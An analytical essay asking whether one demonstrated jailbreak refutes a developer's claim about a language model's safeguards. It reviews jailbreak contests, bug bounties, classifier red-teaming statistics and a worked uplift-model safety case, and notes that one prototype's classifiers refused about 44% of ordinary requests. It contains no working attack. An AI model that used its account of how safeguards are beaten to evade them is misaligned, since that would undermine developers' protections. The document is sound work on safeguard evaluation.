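# Does one demonstrated jailbreak refute a claim about a language model's safeguards?

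## What a safeguard claim says and what one jailbreak can show

A safeguard claim is a developer's statement about how well its protections stop people from getting dangerous help from a large language model. These models learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Their developers worry most about help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its protections. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish safeguard claims when they release a model, outside researchers and government testers respond with jailbreaks, and the two sides often disagree about what the jailbreaks proved. How people interpret a jailbreak can have serious consequences. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after a report of one jailbreak, and Anthropic took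 the model offline for almost three weeks.

People treat different statements about safeguards as one claim. Suppose a skilled attacker needs a month to find a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a cyberattack. This disproves the claim that no one can get such help from the model, but it is also mild evidence that getting it takes a skilled attacker weeks.

### How a guarded model works

Developers protect a model in layers. They start with refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. They then add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which one classifier checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks the request and the answer together before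 the answer reaches the user. Developers also keep logs, search them for patterns of misuse, and suspend or ban accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. They attack their own systems or give others permission to (red-teaming), and many run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. They use what the attackers find to build the next version of the classifiers.

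Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones (false positives), and a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin". The margin complicates the meaning of "jailbreak", because a user can get past a classifier and still only get help with the probably harmless requests inside the margin.

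A jailbreak may also leave some layers of safeguards untested. A harmful answer shows that refusal training and the classifiers failed together at least once, but not whether monitoring would have caught the account the next day. It therefore refutes a developer's claim that the model never gives such answers, but not a claim only that attackers could not work undisturbed for weeks.

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few, or needs reworking for each new one. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, but definitions vary. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude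 Mythos 5* (2026), has a stricter definition, which requires a prompt, script or harness (software wrapped around the model) that lets a user work as if the safeguards were not there. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Perez and Sharma (2026) set a threshold for attacks on a classifier system they helped to develop at Anthropic. To pass, an attack had to draw answers to all eight of their target questions, in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. An attack that drew such answers to only seven would look universal to most people, but it would not contradict Perez and Sharma's statement that no attack had passed.

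### Five forms of claim

The strongest safeguard claim is that something cannot be done, and one counterexample refutes it. Careful developers avoid saying this about jailbreaks in general. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is likely impossible. But developers do make absolute claims about narrower sets of tasks. Anthropic also wrote in that announcement that the classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" on a set of cyberattack tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in the test behind that claim, so a jailbreak does not contradict the test result, only the broader impression a hurried reader takes from it. To refute an absolute claim, a critic therefore has to show both that the jailbreak works and that it unlocked something the developer had ruled out.

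Other claims give a rate, usually the attack success rate. This is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which an attack gets a harmful answer, and the choice between them matters greatly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two attack methods that scored 0.89 and 0.31. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each request, and the other had one. At a 1% chance per try, 392 tries succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the scores gave little information about which method was better.

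Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on three choices: what counts as a harmful answer, which requests attackers want answered, and what resources and information the attackers have. A new jailbreak shifts the estimate, but it is hard to say how far. Someone searched for the jailbreak, so it is not a random draw from the attempts that the rate describes, and critics seldom count the failures that came before it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this kind of red-teaming as an "existence proof" and object only when people treat it as a measurement. A single jailbreak refutes a claimed rate of exactly zero, but it is roughly what everyone should have expected if the claimed rate was 0.1%.

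A developer may instead report that nobody found a jailbreak in a given number of hours. Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, and Perez and Sharma reported over 1,700 hours of red-teaming on their system. If someone later finds a universal jailbreak, these reports remain true because they describe past testing, but the discovery weakens the confidence that people drew from them.

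That confidence deserved some caution from the start. Suppose jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate per hour of searching. A thousand hours without one then rule out, at the usual 95% level, rates above about three per thousand hours, or one every 330 hours. Ten people working full time for a month put in about 1,600 hours, so they could still find several despite the clean record. Assuming a constant rate also favors the developer, because an hour of searching by the best attacker in the world is far more productive than an hour by the average bounty hunter, and new methods can make earlier searches irrelevant.

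Claims about how much time or money a jailbreak takes are closer to developers' stated goals. Anthropic's stated goal was to make any remaining jailbreak slow and expensive enough that the company could detect it and intervene before anyone used it at scale. The claim "finding a jailbreak takes at least C", where C is an amount of time or money, is refuted only if someone finds one with less and has a record of what they spent. A demonstration without that record doesn't show whether the claim is true or false.

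Even a good log needs interpretation. Imagine that 100 people search for 40 hours each, except for one who succeeds in the tenth hour and stops. That person spent 10 hours, but the group spent nearly 4,000. The result refutes a claim that nobody could find a jailbreak in under 100 hours. It doesn't refute a claim that an attacker should expect to spend 1,000 hours, because the relevant number there is the group's total. The effort needed to find a method also differs from the effort needed to use it, which is almost nothing once the finder posts it online. Clymer and colleagues worry that people who mean no harm may find and share jailbreaks that others then misuse.

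The most elaborate claims are that, with the safeguards in place, the model adds less than some threshold T of expected harm, measured in deaths or money per year. Clymer and colleagues build their example around such a claim and support it with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Their estimate starts from uplift, which is how much the model's help adds to what an attacker could do with other available tools. It also depends on how many people try, how long they persist, how much damage a successful attempt does, how much time the safeguards add to an attack, and how quickly the developer fixes vulnerabilities. A jailbreak bears directly on the time the safeguards add, but it can't show by itself whether expected harm exceeds T. Expected harm may stay below T if the developer had allowed for occasional jailbreaks and closes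 this one within a week, but it may exceed T if the jailbreak is universal and an attacker needs only a few days of help.

### The average and the worst case

A small calculation shows how one finding can barely matter to a claim about rates and matter enormously to an attacker.

Suppose testers send a guarded model 10,000 forbidden requests, each disguised differently, and get no harmful answer. The true rate p at which such requests succeed could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. This value of p is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate testers would see no successes less than 5% of the time.

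Now let one of the 10,000 succeed. The upper bound becomes the value of p at which the probability of seeing at most one success,

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ + 10,000 × p × (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹⁹,

falls to 5%. That happens at about 0.047%. The best single estimate moves from zero to 0.01%. For anyone who cares about the average attempt, very little has happened.

An attacker can resend a disguise that worked, and so has no reason to care about the average attempt. Suppose that one disguise in a set of 10,000 works one time in 100 and the others never work. The average success rate over the whole set is one in a million, and a person who picked disguises at random would have about a 0.01% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. A person who knew which disguise to send would have a 63% chance in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300, since the probability of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ᴷ.

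Both calculations assume independent trials. For the upper bound, each trial must be a separate draw from the same population of attempts, so 10,000 variations on one weak idea don't count as 10,000 trials. For the repeated attack, every try must have the same 1% chance whatever happened before, which may not hold in a real system. If the developer bans an account after 20 blocked requests, each account gives the attacker an 18% chance of success instead of the 63% from 100 tries. The 1% may also reflect doubt about whether the method works at all. If there is a 1% chance that it always works and a 99% chance that it never does, 100 tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

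A critic can settle that doubt by repeating the attack and reporting how many tries succeeded. This is one reason it matters whether a jailbreak is reproducible, meaning that it works again when someone repeats it. Anyone who calls a jailbreak reproducible should specify whether the finder or someone else repeated it, whether it works on other requests, and whether it still works after the developer's fix.

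The gap between average and worst case is large in real models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. With randomness switched off, so that the model gives one fixed answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers drawn for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These models had no classifiers or account bans around them, and an automatic grader decided which answers were harmful. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself mark 63% of requests as broken after 10,000 answers, so grading error could explain some of the rise. I don't expect it to explain all of the rise, but I trust the exact percentages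 less than the direction.

The direction is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the "worst-query risk" of a set of requests as the highest chance that any single request in it gets a harmful answer. They found that this risk grows with the size of the set regularly enough to forecast. From 900 requests they predicted the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer can use such a forecast to judge how surprising a new jailbreak is. Finding a request that works 1% of the time changes little if the forecast already allowed for one, but it means something is wrong with the forecast if the predicted worst case was 0.01%. The method covers only attackers who do not adapt to the model's responses, and those who do may do considerably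 better.

### Why observation can show insecurity but never security

This asymmetry was known in computer security long before it came up for language models. Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, published in *PNAS*, that observation can show a system to be insecure but can never show it to be secure. Calling a system secure means that certain bad things will never happen. One break-in refutes that claim, but ten years without one cannot prove it, because a break-in could still happen. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Standard advice calls such a password insecure, and no number of further years without incident could prove the advice wrong.

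Herley mainly criticizes people who say that a system is insecure, even though critics need only one success and developers can never finish proving their case. "These safeguards are enough" is falsifiable, since one successful attack refutes it. "Without this extra safeguard the model is insecure" is not falsifiable, because refuting it would require pointing to a model that lacks the safeguard and is secure, and nobody can observe that a model is secure. "Someone will break it", with no date attached, is also unfalsifiable, because a break would confirm it but no period without one would count against it. Herley singles out conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which have the same defect because nobody can ever show convincingly that an attacker met them.

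Countermeasures therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. For a guarded model, the downside is more false positives. A developer that widens its classifiers after every jailbreak will hear from users whose harmless requests it now blocks, but it will never observe that the wider setting was unnecessary.

Herley complains that unfalsifiable claims reverse the burden of proof, because they treat the hypothesis that a measure is unnecessary or has no effect as refuted by default. Applied to safeguards, this objection places a burden on both developers and critics. A developer should state which requests and attackers its claim covers, over what period, and what result would refute it. Pointing to a year without known failures is not enough. A critic who says the safeguards have failed should provide a demonstration that others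 can check, and one is enough. A critic who says they will fail should give a date or a budget. For example, a developer can test the claim "five people will break this within a month" by hiring five people.

Herley's asymmetry concerns a yes-or-no property, but several of the claims above are matters of degree, so observation can support them as well as count against them. Ten thousand independent trials without a successful jailbreak make a 1% success rate very implausible. Observation is less useful when harms are rare and severe. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, detecting whether a protection makes any difference would probably take millions of users and several years. A claim that expected harm from a catastrophe is below T is even harder to test, since no one can check it by waiting. It has to rest on an argument, and a flaw in that argument would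 not show that the claim is false.

### Contradicting a conclusion and breaking the step to it

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of "defeater", or counter-evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in the case at hand. Suppose a visitor concludes that a wall is red because it looks red. A receipt for white paint rebuts the conclusion. The discovery that all the lamps in the room are red undercuts it. The wall may well be red, but its looking red is no longer much reason to think so.

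Engineers use the same distinction for assurance cases, a broader class of structured arguments that includes safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares searching for defeaters in an argument to searching for hazards in a critical system. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the notation for both kinds in a common standard for diagramming such arguments. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists another kind, the undermining defeater, which gives a reason to think the evidence itself is unreliable.

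One argument that Fable 5's safeguards are hard to beat is that a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak found with little effort would rebut the conclusion. Proof that the bounty hunters did not know the strongest current methods would undercut the inference. The bounty would still have produced no universal jailbreak, and the safeguards might still be hard to beat, but the result would no longer give much reason to believe they are. Proof that the graders had overlooked successful attacks would undermine the evidence.

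A single jailbreak can refute one claim about safeguards and only weaken the support for another. Suppose an amateur finds a narrow jailbreak in an afternoon. This refutes the claim "no one can get this answer". It is consistent with the report that nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, but it weakens the inference from that report to "the safeguards are robust", because it suggests that the bounty was a poor sample of the attempts made outside it. It can also weaken the argument that expected harm is below a ceiling, T. Clymer and colleagues assume that red team members are more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for. An amateur who quickly does what the red team could not is evidence against that assumption. The estimate of total harm is then less well supported, although the true figure may still be below T.

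A developer has to withdraw or narrow a claim that has been rebutted, but has to answer an undercutting defeater with new grounds for the claim. Pointing out that nobody has shown any serious harm does not answer an undercutting defeater, because the critic never said that anyone had. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a strict rule under which a safety case is incomplete, and its top claim has no support, until the developer has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Undercutting an argument for safety leaves the model's safety unknown, so a critic who claims that the model is dangerous needs separate evidence.

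## Anthropic's 2025 contests to find a universal jailbreak

Early in 2025 Anthropic reported on two contests in which it paid outsiders to break a new set of safety classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first contest, but a team found one within a week in the second. In both contests, a jailbreak counted as universal only if a single method got detailed answers to every question on a fixed list, and much of what Anthropic has since claimed about these classifiers depends on that definition.

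### The first contest

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Perez, Sharma and other Anthropic researchers, describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the model's answer as it appears. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's current models.

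Anthropic ran the contest through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 actively participated, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. From usage logs and participants' own reports, Perez and Sharma estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total over two months, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually cites the low end of that interval, as "over 3,000 hours". Perez and Sharma warn that people may have overstated their hours.

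All participants tried to get the model to answer the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if a single method got detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions the reported method got the model to answer, and paid out $95,000 in all.

To decide what counted as detailed, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to help with any request. Anthropic used this model's answers to the ten questions to make a rubric for each question, listing specific points that a useful answer would contain. Another language model scored each contestant's answer against the rubric. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the helpful-only model's average. On one question, the helpful-only model averaged 9.2 points out of 12, so five points were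 enough to pass. For most of the contest, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

Participants submitted 113 reports. None succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. Perez and Sharma also applied a stricter standard, which required an answer to be as detailed as the helpful-only model's. By that standard, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six, even with all of their reports combined.

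These counts are rough and could err in either direction. Perez and Sharma found that the best reports had mostly exploited the grading. Long answers on harmless related topics earned rubric points, so some of the passes at half marks would have given a weapon-maker little help. But participants earned nothing extra for scoring above half marks, so the counts under the stricter standard may understate what they could have extracted.

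One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but Perez and Sharma traced it to a programming error and did not count it. The error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report is fair if the claim is about the classifiers, but it would count against a claim about the whole system, since the attacker gets the answer whichever component fails.

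The bigger limitation is that the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing more requests makes a system harder to jailbreak, and a system that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. The contest showed that classifiers could hold off skilled people for a long time, but the system they protected refused too many ordinary requests for any company to sell it.

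### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack another classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This time there were eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader checked answers as participants went along. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak.

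Nearly 14,000 people took part. Anthropic's main figures cover only the 339 who passed at least one level, who together had over 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one entrant's method universal. It judged a second borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and rework the method for some others. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

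All four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, so for someone who wanted exactly those answers, the safeguards failed four times. The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks matters for a new question, because a universal jailbreak should work on it with little extra effort, while someone with a collection of narrow ones has to start searching again.

Even the successful methods took considerable work to apply to new questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four entrants needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After they had answered seven questions, the eighth still took at least three hours of active work. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. An attacker outside a contest has no grader and would have to follow an answer to find out whether it was right. Anthropic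 also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and patched the weaknesses their users found.

The pass mark also varied more than "half the detail" suggests. Judging by the scores that Anthropic published, it ranged from 42% of the helpful-only model's average on one question to 91% on another. The grader made some mistakes, although Anthropic found that a better grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions. A fault in the interface let some people advance without jailbreaking the model, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported during the contest.

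The second contest hardly contradicted the first, if the first is treated as a measurement. Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about one every 1,600 hours. The second contest's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well inside that range. The comparison is loose because the two contests used different classifiers and different questions, but given these figures, the second result should not have been surprising. It refuted only the belief that classifiers of this kind had no universal jailbreaks.

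### The automated test

Anthropic also ran a separate test without human contestants. Researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, then sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the attack success rate, the share of those prompts that got a harmful answer, from 86% to 4.4%.

This figure is an average over attempts, so it is a poor guide to the chances of an attacker who can reuse one of the roughly 440 prompts that worked. The contestants also spent most of their time adjusting their prompts to what the classifiers blocked, which a test with a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure.

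The figure depends heavily on which prompts are tested. Perez and Sharma ran a similar comparison on a random tenth of the prompts from the first contest. Claude with its ordinary safety training and no classifiers gave passing answers to about 14% of them, and adding both classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. Even the helpful-only model gave passing answers to only 16%, probably because contestants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The rate without classifiers was 86% in the large test and 14% in this one, mostly because the prompts and grading differed. The large test had a lower pass mark, which required an answer to cover only a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only model's answers.

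The automated test is good for comparing two systems under the same attack. A drop from 86% to 4.4% is strong evidence that the classifiers stop most known methods, but poor evidence about universal jailbreaks. Although Perez and Sharma looked for one in this data and found no single way of transforming a prompt that got answers to all ten questions, people attacking classifiers of the same kind found a universal jailbreak in a week.

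### Why one method had to answer everything

Anthropic tested for universality because the attacker it had in mind was a non-expert. Perez and Sharma reason that a non-expert who wants to build such a weapon needs specific help at many different steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A method that works on only one question leaves this person stuck at the next. A universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model without safeguards.

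They illustrate this with a simple model of a project in which every one of N steps must succeed. With help as detailed as the helpful-only model's, a step succeeds 95% of the time. With half that detail, it succeeds 50% of the time. Going by their most successful contestant, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of success per step is then

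0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

For a project of 50 steps, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with an unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with the guarded one. Perez and Sharma present this only as an illustration. It assumes, among other simplifications, that the steps are independent and equally hard and that failed steps can't be retried.

Nearly all of the protection in this model comes from the number of steps. Someone who needs help with only two steps succeeds 59% of the time with safeguards and 90% of the time without them, so the safeguards provide some protection, but not enough to be reassuring.

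The software developer Simon Willison raised this problem on the day the public demonstration opened. He was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also show concerning gaps in the protection.

How much a narrow jailbreak matters depends on what help attackers need. Anthropic's test is about right for attackers who need help with everything, but competent attackers who are stuck at one point may need only a narrow jailbreak for that point. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concluded after consulting biosecurity experts that most of the added risk comes from help with long processes that require repeated interactions. It also noted that these processes often have one or more bottleneck steps. A partial jailbreak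 would be most useful in that situation. In its safeguards report from the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker against threats for which a little guidance is enough. It considered such threats less likely but said it was unsure.

Willison's objection is stronger against the headline "no universal jailbreak" than against the research. Anthropic paid for partial successes in the first contest, and Perez and Sharma published how many questions each reported jailbreak got the model to answer. The headline omits both facts, so a reader who sees only the headline can't tell whether the best attack got answers to one question or nine.

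### What ten answers out of ten can show

Suppose a method works on a share p of all questions of some kind, and testers choose n of those questions at random. The chance that the method answers all n is pⁿ. To find the lowest p that is still plausible at the 95% level, set pⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives

p = 0.05^(1/n).

If the method answers ten out of ten questions, the lower bound on the share it works on is 74%, because a method that worked on a smaller share would answer all ten less than 5% of the time. The bound is 69% for eight out of eight, the result in the public demonstration. For one out of one it is 5%, so a single successful answer is almost no evidence that the method works broadly.

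By the same reasoning, a method that succeeds on seven out of ten questions works on at least 39% of such questions, and one that succeeds on nine works on at least 61%. A report with seven answers would fail Anthropic's test, but it would still be much better evidence of breadth than a critic's flawless demonstration on one question.

All of these figures assume a random sample of questions, and neither contest used one. Anthropic chose the questions, and those in the first contest had to be safe to give to hundreds of strangers, which probably excluded some that a weapon-maker would most want answered. The questions also varied greatly in difficulty, with only four reports passing on the hardest question in the first contest and more than 30 on the easiest. A different set of ten questions could have made the same methods look considerably broader or narrower.

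A second problem is that participants knew the questions from the start and could keep adjusting a method until it worked on all of them. Ten successes out of ten therefore partly reflect how well the method fits those ten questions, and the true share could be well below 74%. After seven successes, the eighth question took three or more hours, which suggests that this effect was real, since a fully general method should have worked on it in minutes. A contest could avoid the problem by holding back some questions until a participant had submitted a method, then reporting how many of them the method answered without changes.

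OpenAI used the same all-questions rule for biological risks. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the contest's questions from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept those prizes and also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. The one-prompt requirement for the $25,000 prize is somewhat stricter than Anthropic's rule, which seems to have allowed small changes from one question to the next.

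OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) shortened the list to five questions. Success on all five shows a share of at least 55%, so a universal jailbreak under the newer rule is weaker evidence of breadth than one under the older rule, despite the shared name. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for defeating a "predefined biosafety challenge". It did not say how many questions the challenge contains.

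All four announcements allowed smaller awards for partial wins. But participants in OpenAI's bounties and Anthropic's current bounty sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's terms (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*) also keep the questions secret. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks on biological safeguards. Still, when a developer reports that such a program found no universal jailbreak, outsiders can't see how close anyone came unless the developer publishes that too.

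### How the claim changed

Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak has changed. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which announced Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, described them as exploits that work "across a wide range of areas". In the 2025 paper, Perez and Sharma defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a single domain. The contest rule required success on all ten questions. The paper's abstract used a different combination of criteria, reporting that nobody had matched an unguarded model's level of detail on most of the questions.

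The paper's statements about the result are all true, but each combines a lenient standard with a strict one. The contest rule required answers to all the questions at half the detail, while the abstract's standard was answers to most of the questions at full detail. Nine reports contained answers to most of the questions at half the detail. Someone who applied the lenient standard to both the number of questions and the level of detail could have announced nine universal jailbreaks, but this would also have been unfair, because so many of the high-scoring answers had exploited the rubric.

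After the public demonstration, Anthropic reported the universal jailbreak and concluded that the classifiers could help reduce the risk, especially in combination with other methods. By May 2025 Anthropic was saying that it mainly intended to limit the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks, and that red-teaming had already found a small number of potentially effective ones, for which it had fixes. Because this claim is a matter of degree, a single new jailbreak weakens it much less than it would weaken a claim that the system withstands universal jailbreaks.

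In January 2026 Anthropic introduced a successor system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the first-generation classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, and that a bug bounty program had found one. This conflates the two contests, since the original bounty found none and the public demonstration found one. The count is also flattering, because in the paper on the successor Perez and Sharma report four more, found on a later implementation of the same two-classifier design.

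That paper compares four systems. The first, the "last generation", has separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second replaces them with one "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. The third saves money by having a cheap classifier screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a better classifier. The fourth, the production version, does the first screening with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. Red-teamers attacked each system with eight questions, again with a pass mark of half the unguarded model's score. Perez and Sharma call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it passes on more than five of the eight.

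| System | Attempts | Attacks that passed on six or more questions | Of these, passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks on the previous generation took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' own reports, and the one on the exchange classifier took 100. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. It got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, so it is not a universal jailbreak under the contest rule. But a footnote in the same paper defines universal jailbreaks as methods that consistently work on "a majority of target queries", and six out of eight is a majority. The claim that the production version had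 no universal jailbreak is therefore true under the rule in the paper's abstract but doubtful under the footnote's definition.

The production version has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at about 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the last generation. But these rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the production version were as weak as the last generation, red-teamers would find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none. The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence of improvement. At the last generation's rate, red-teamers would find about 1.1 on average, and would have a 32% chance of finding none.

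The attempts came at almost two a minute, so they surely weren't independent either. For the two newer systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted money from partial successes toward universal ones, all of which should have made a universal jailbreak somewhat more likely to turn up. The new system may well be harder to break than the systems before it, but the red-teaming results alone don't establish that. It is clearly better at letting ordinary traffic through, refusing only 0.05% of it, compared with 44% for the 2025 prototype.

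According to another footnote, no one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a more direct reason for caution. Perez and Sharma mention no comparable success by experts against the production version, but they don't say how hard experts tried to break it.

A universal jailbreak can also make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Perez and Sharma tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, using two attacks of the kind that beat the previous generation of classifiers. The model answered 74% correctly without an attack, 49% with the first and 32% with the second. The gap between the two attacks worried Perez and Sharma because it suggests that someone could find another that weakens the model less.

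Anthropic still relies on the distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks, as Willison (2026) noted when the company described the jailbreak behind the US order against Fable 5 as potentially narrow. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since found a universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers, which it announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. Anthropic confirmed that this jailbreak would have met the bounty's standard. The institute did not say which generation of the classifiers it attacked, so its result can't settle whether the January 2026 claim about the production version still holds.

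## A worked safety case in which a jailbreak changes a risk estimate

Anthropic's contests measured how long people took to find a universal jailbreak, but a developer can't tell from that time alone whether a model is safe enough to release. Needing fifty hours to find a jailbreak might stop someone who would give up after a weekend but barely slow someone who has set aside a year. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published an example safety case to show how a developer could use the time required to estimate expected harm. It is the fullest statement of the view that a jailbreak changes a risk estimate. The developer, assistant and threat in the example are all hypothetical.

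### From effort to expected harm

The developer first chooses T, the maximum expected harm per year that it will let its assistant add. Experts then judge that the assistant could add that much harm only by helping novices follow one pathway. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The experts estimate the number of attempts, their length, the damage they would cause, and how likely an attempt is to succeed without the assistant. Tests of the assistant without its safeguards show how much its help would raise that likelihood.

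A red team then measures the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Its members work through a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. Members have an easier job than real attackers, because they can start with the easiest requests and they see a grader's score for each answer. Banning their accounts would waste their time, so the developer instead adds the time a separate team needed to get around bans to their hours.

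An "uplift model" combines these estimates. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time t that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for a world without its assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must be below T. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the unguarded assistant's success curve. This must be a slip, since it would make every guarded assistant appear to reduce risk.)

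Clymer and colleagues derive the guarded success curve from the unguarded one. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. Getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, which the developer estimates from the red team's results. Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

An attacker who faces safeguards reaches the same chance of success as one who doesn't, but later. The safeguards reduce risk in this model because some attackers give up before then.

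This example uses invented numbers to show how a jailbreak changes the result. Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year, each attempt lasts 200 days, and a success does $1 billion of damage. Without the assistant, 0.1% of attempts succeed. With 200 days of unguarded help, 2% succeed, and the chance of success grows with the square of the days of help, so 100 days give 0.5%. If novices spend a day getting past the safeguards for every day of help, a 200-day attempt includes 100 days of help. Expected damage is $250 million a year, compared with $50 million without the assistant, so the uplift is $200 million. Let T be $300 million.

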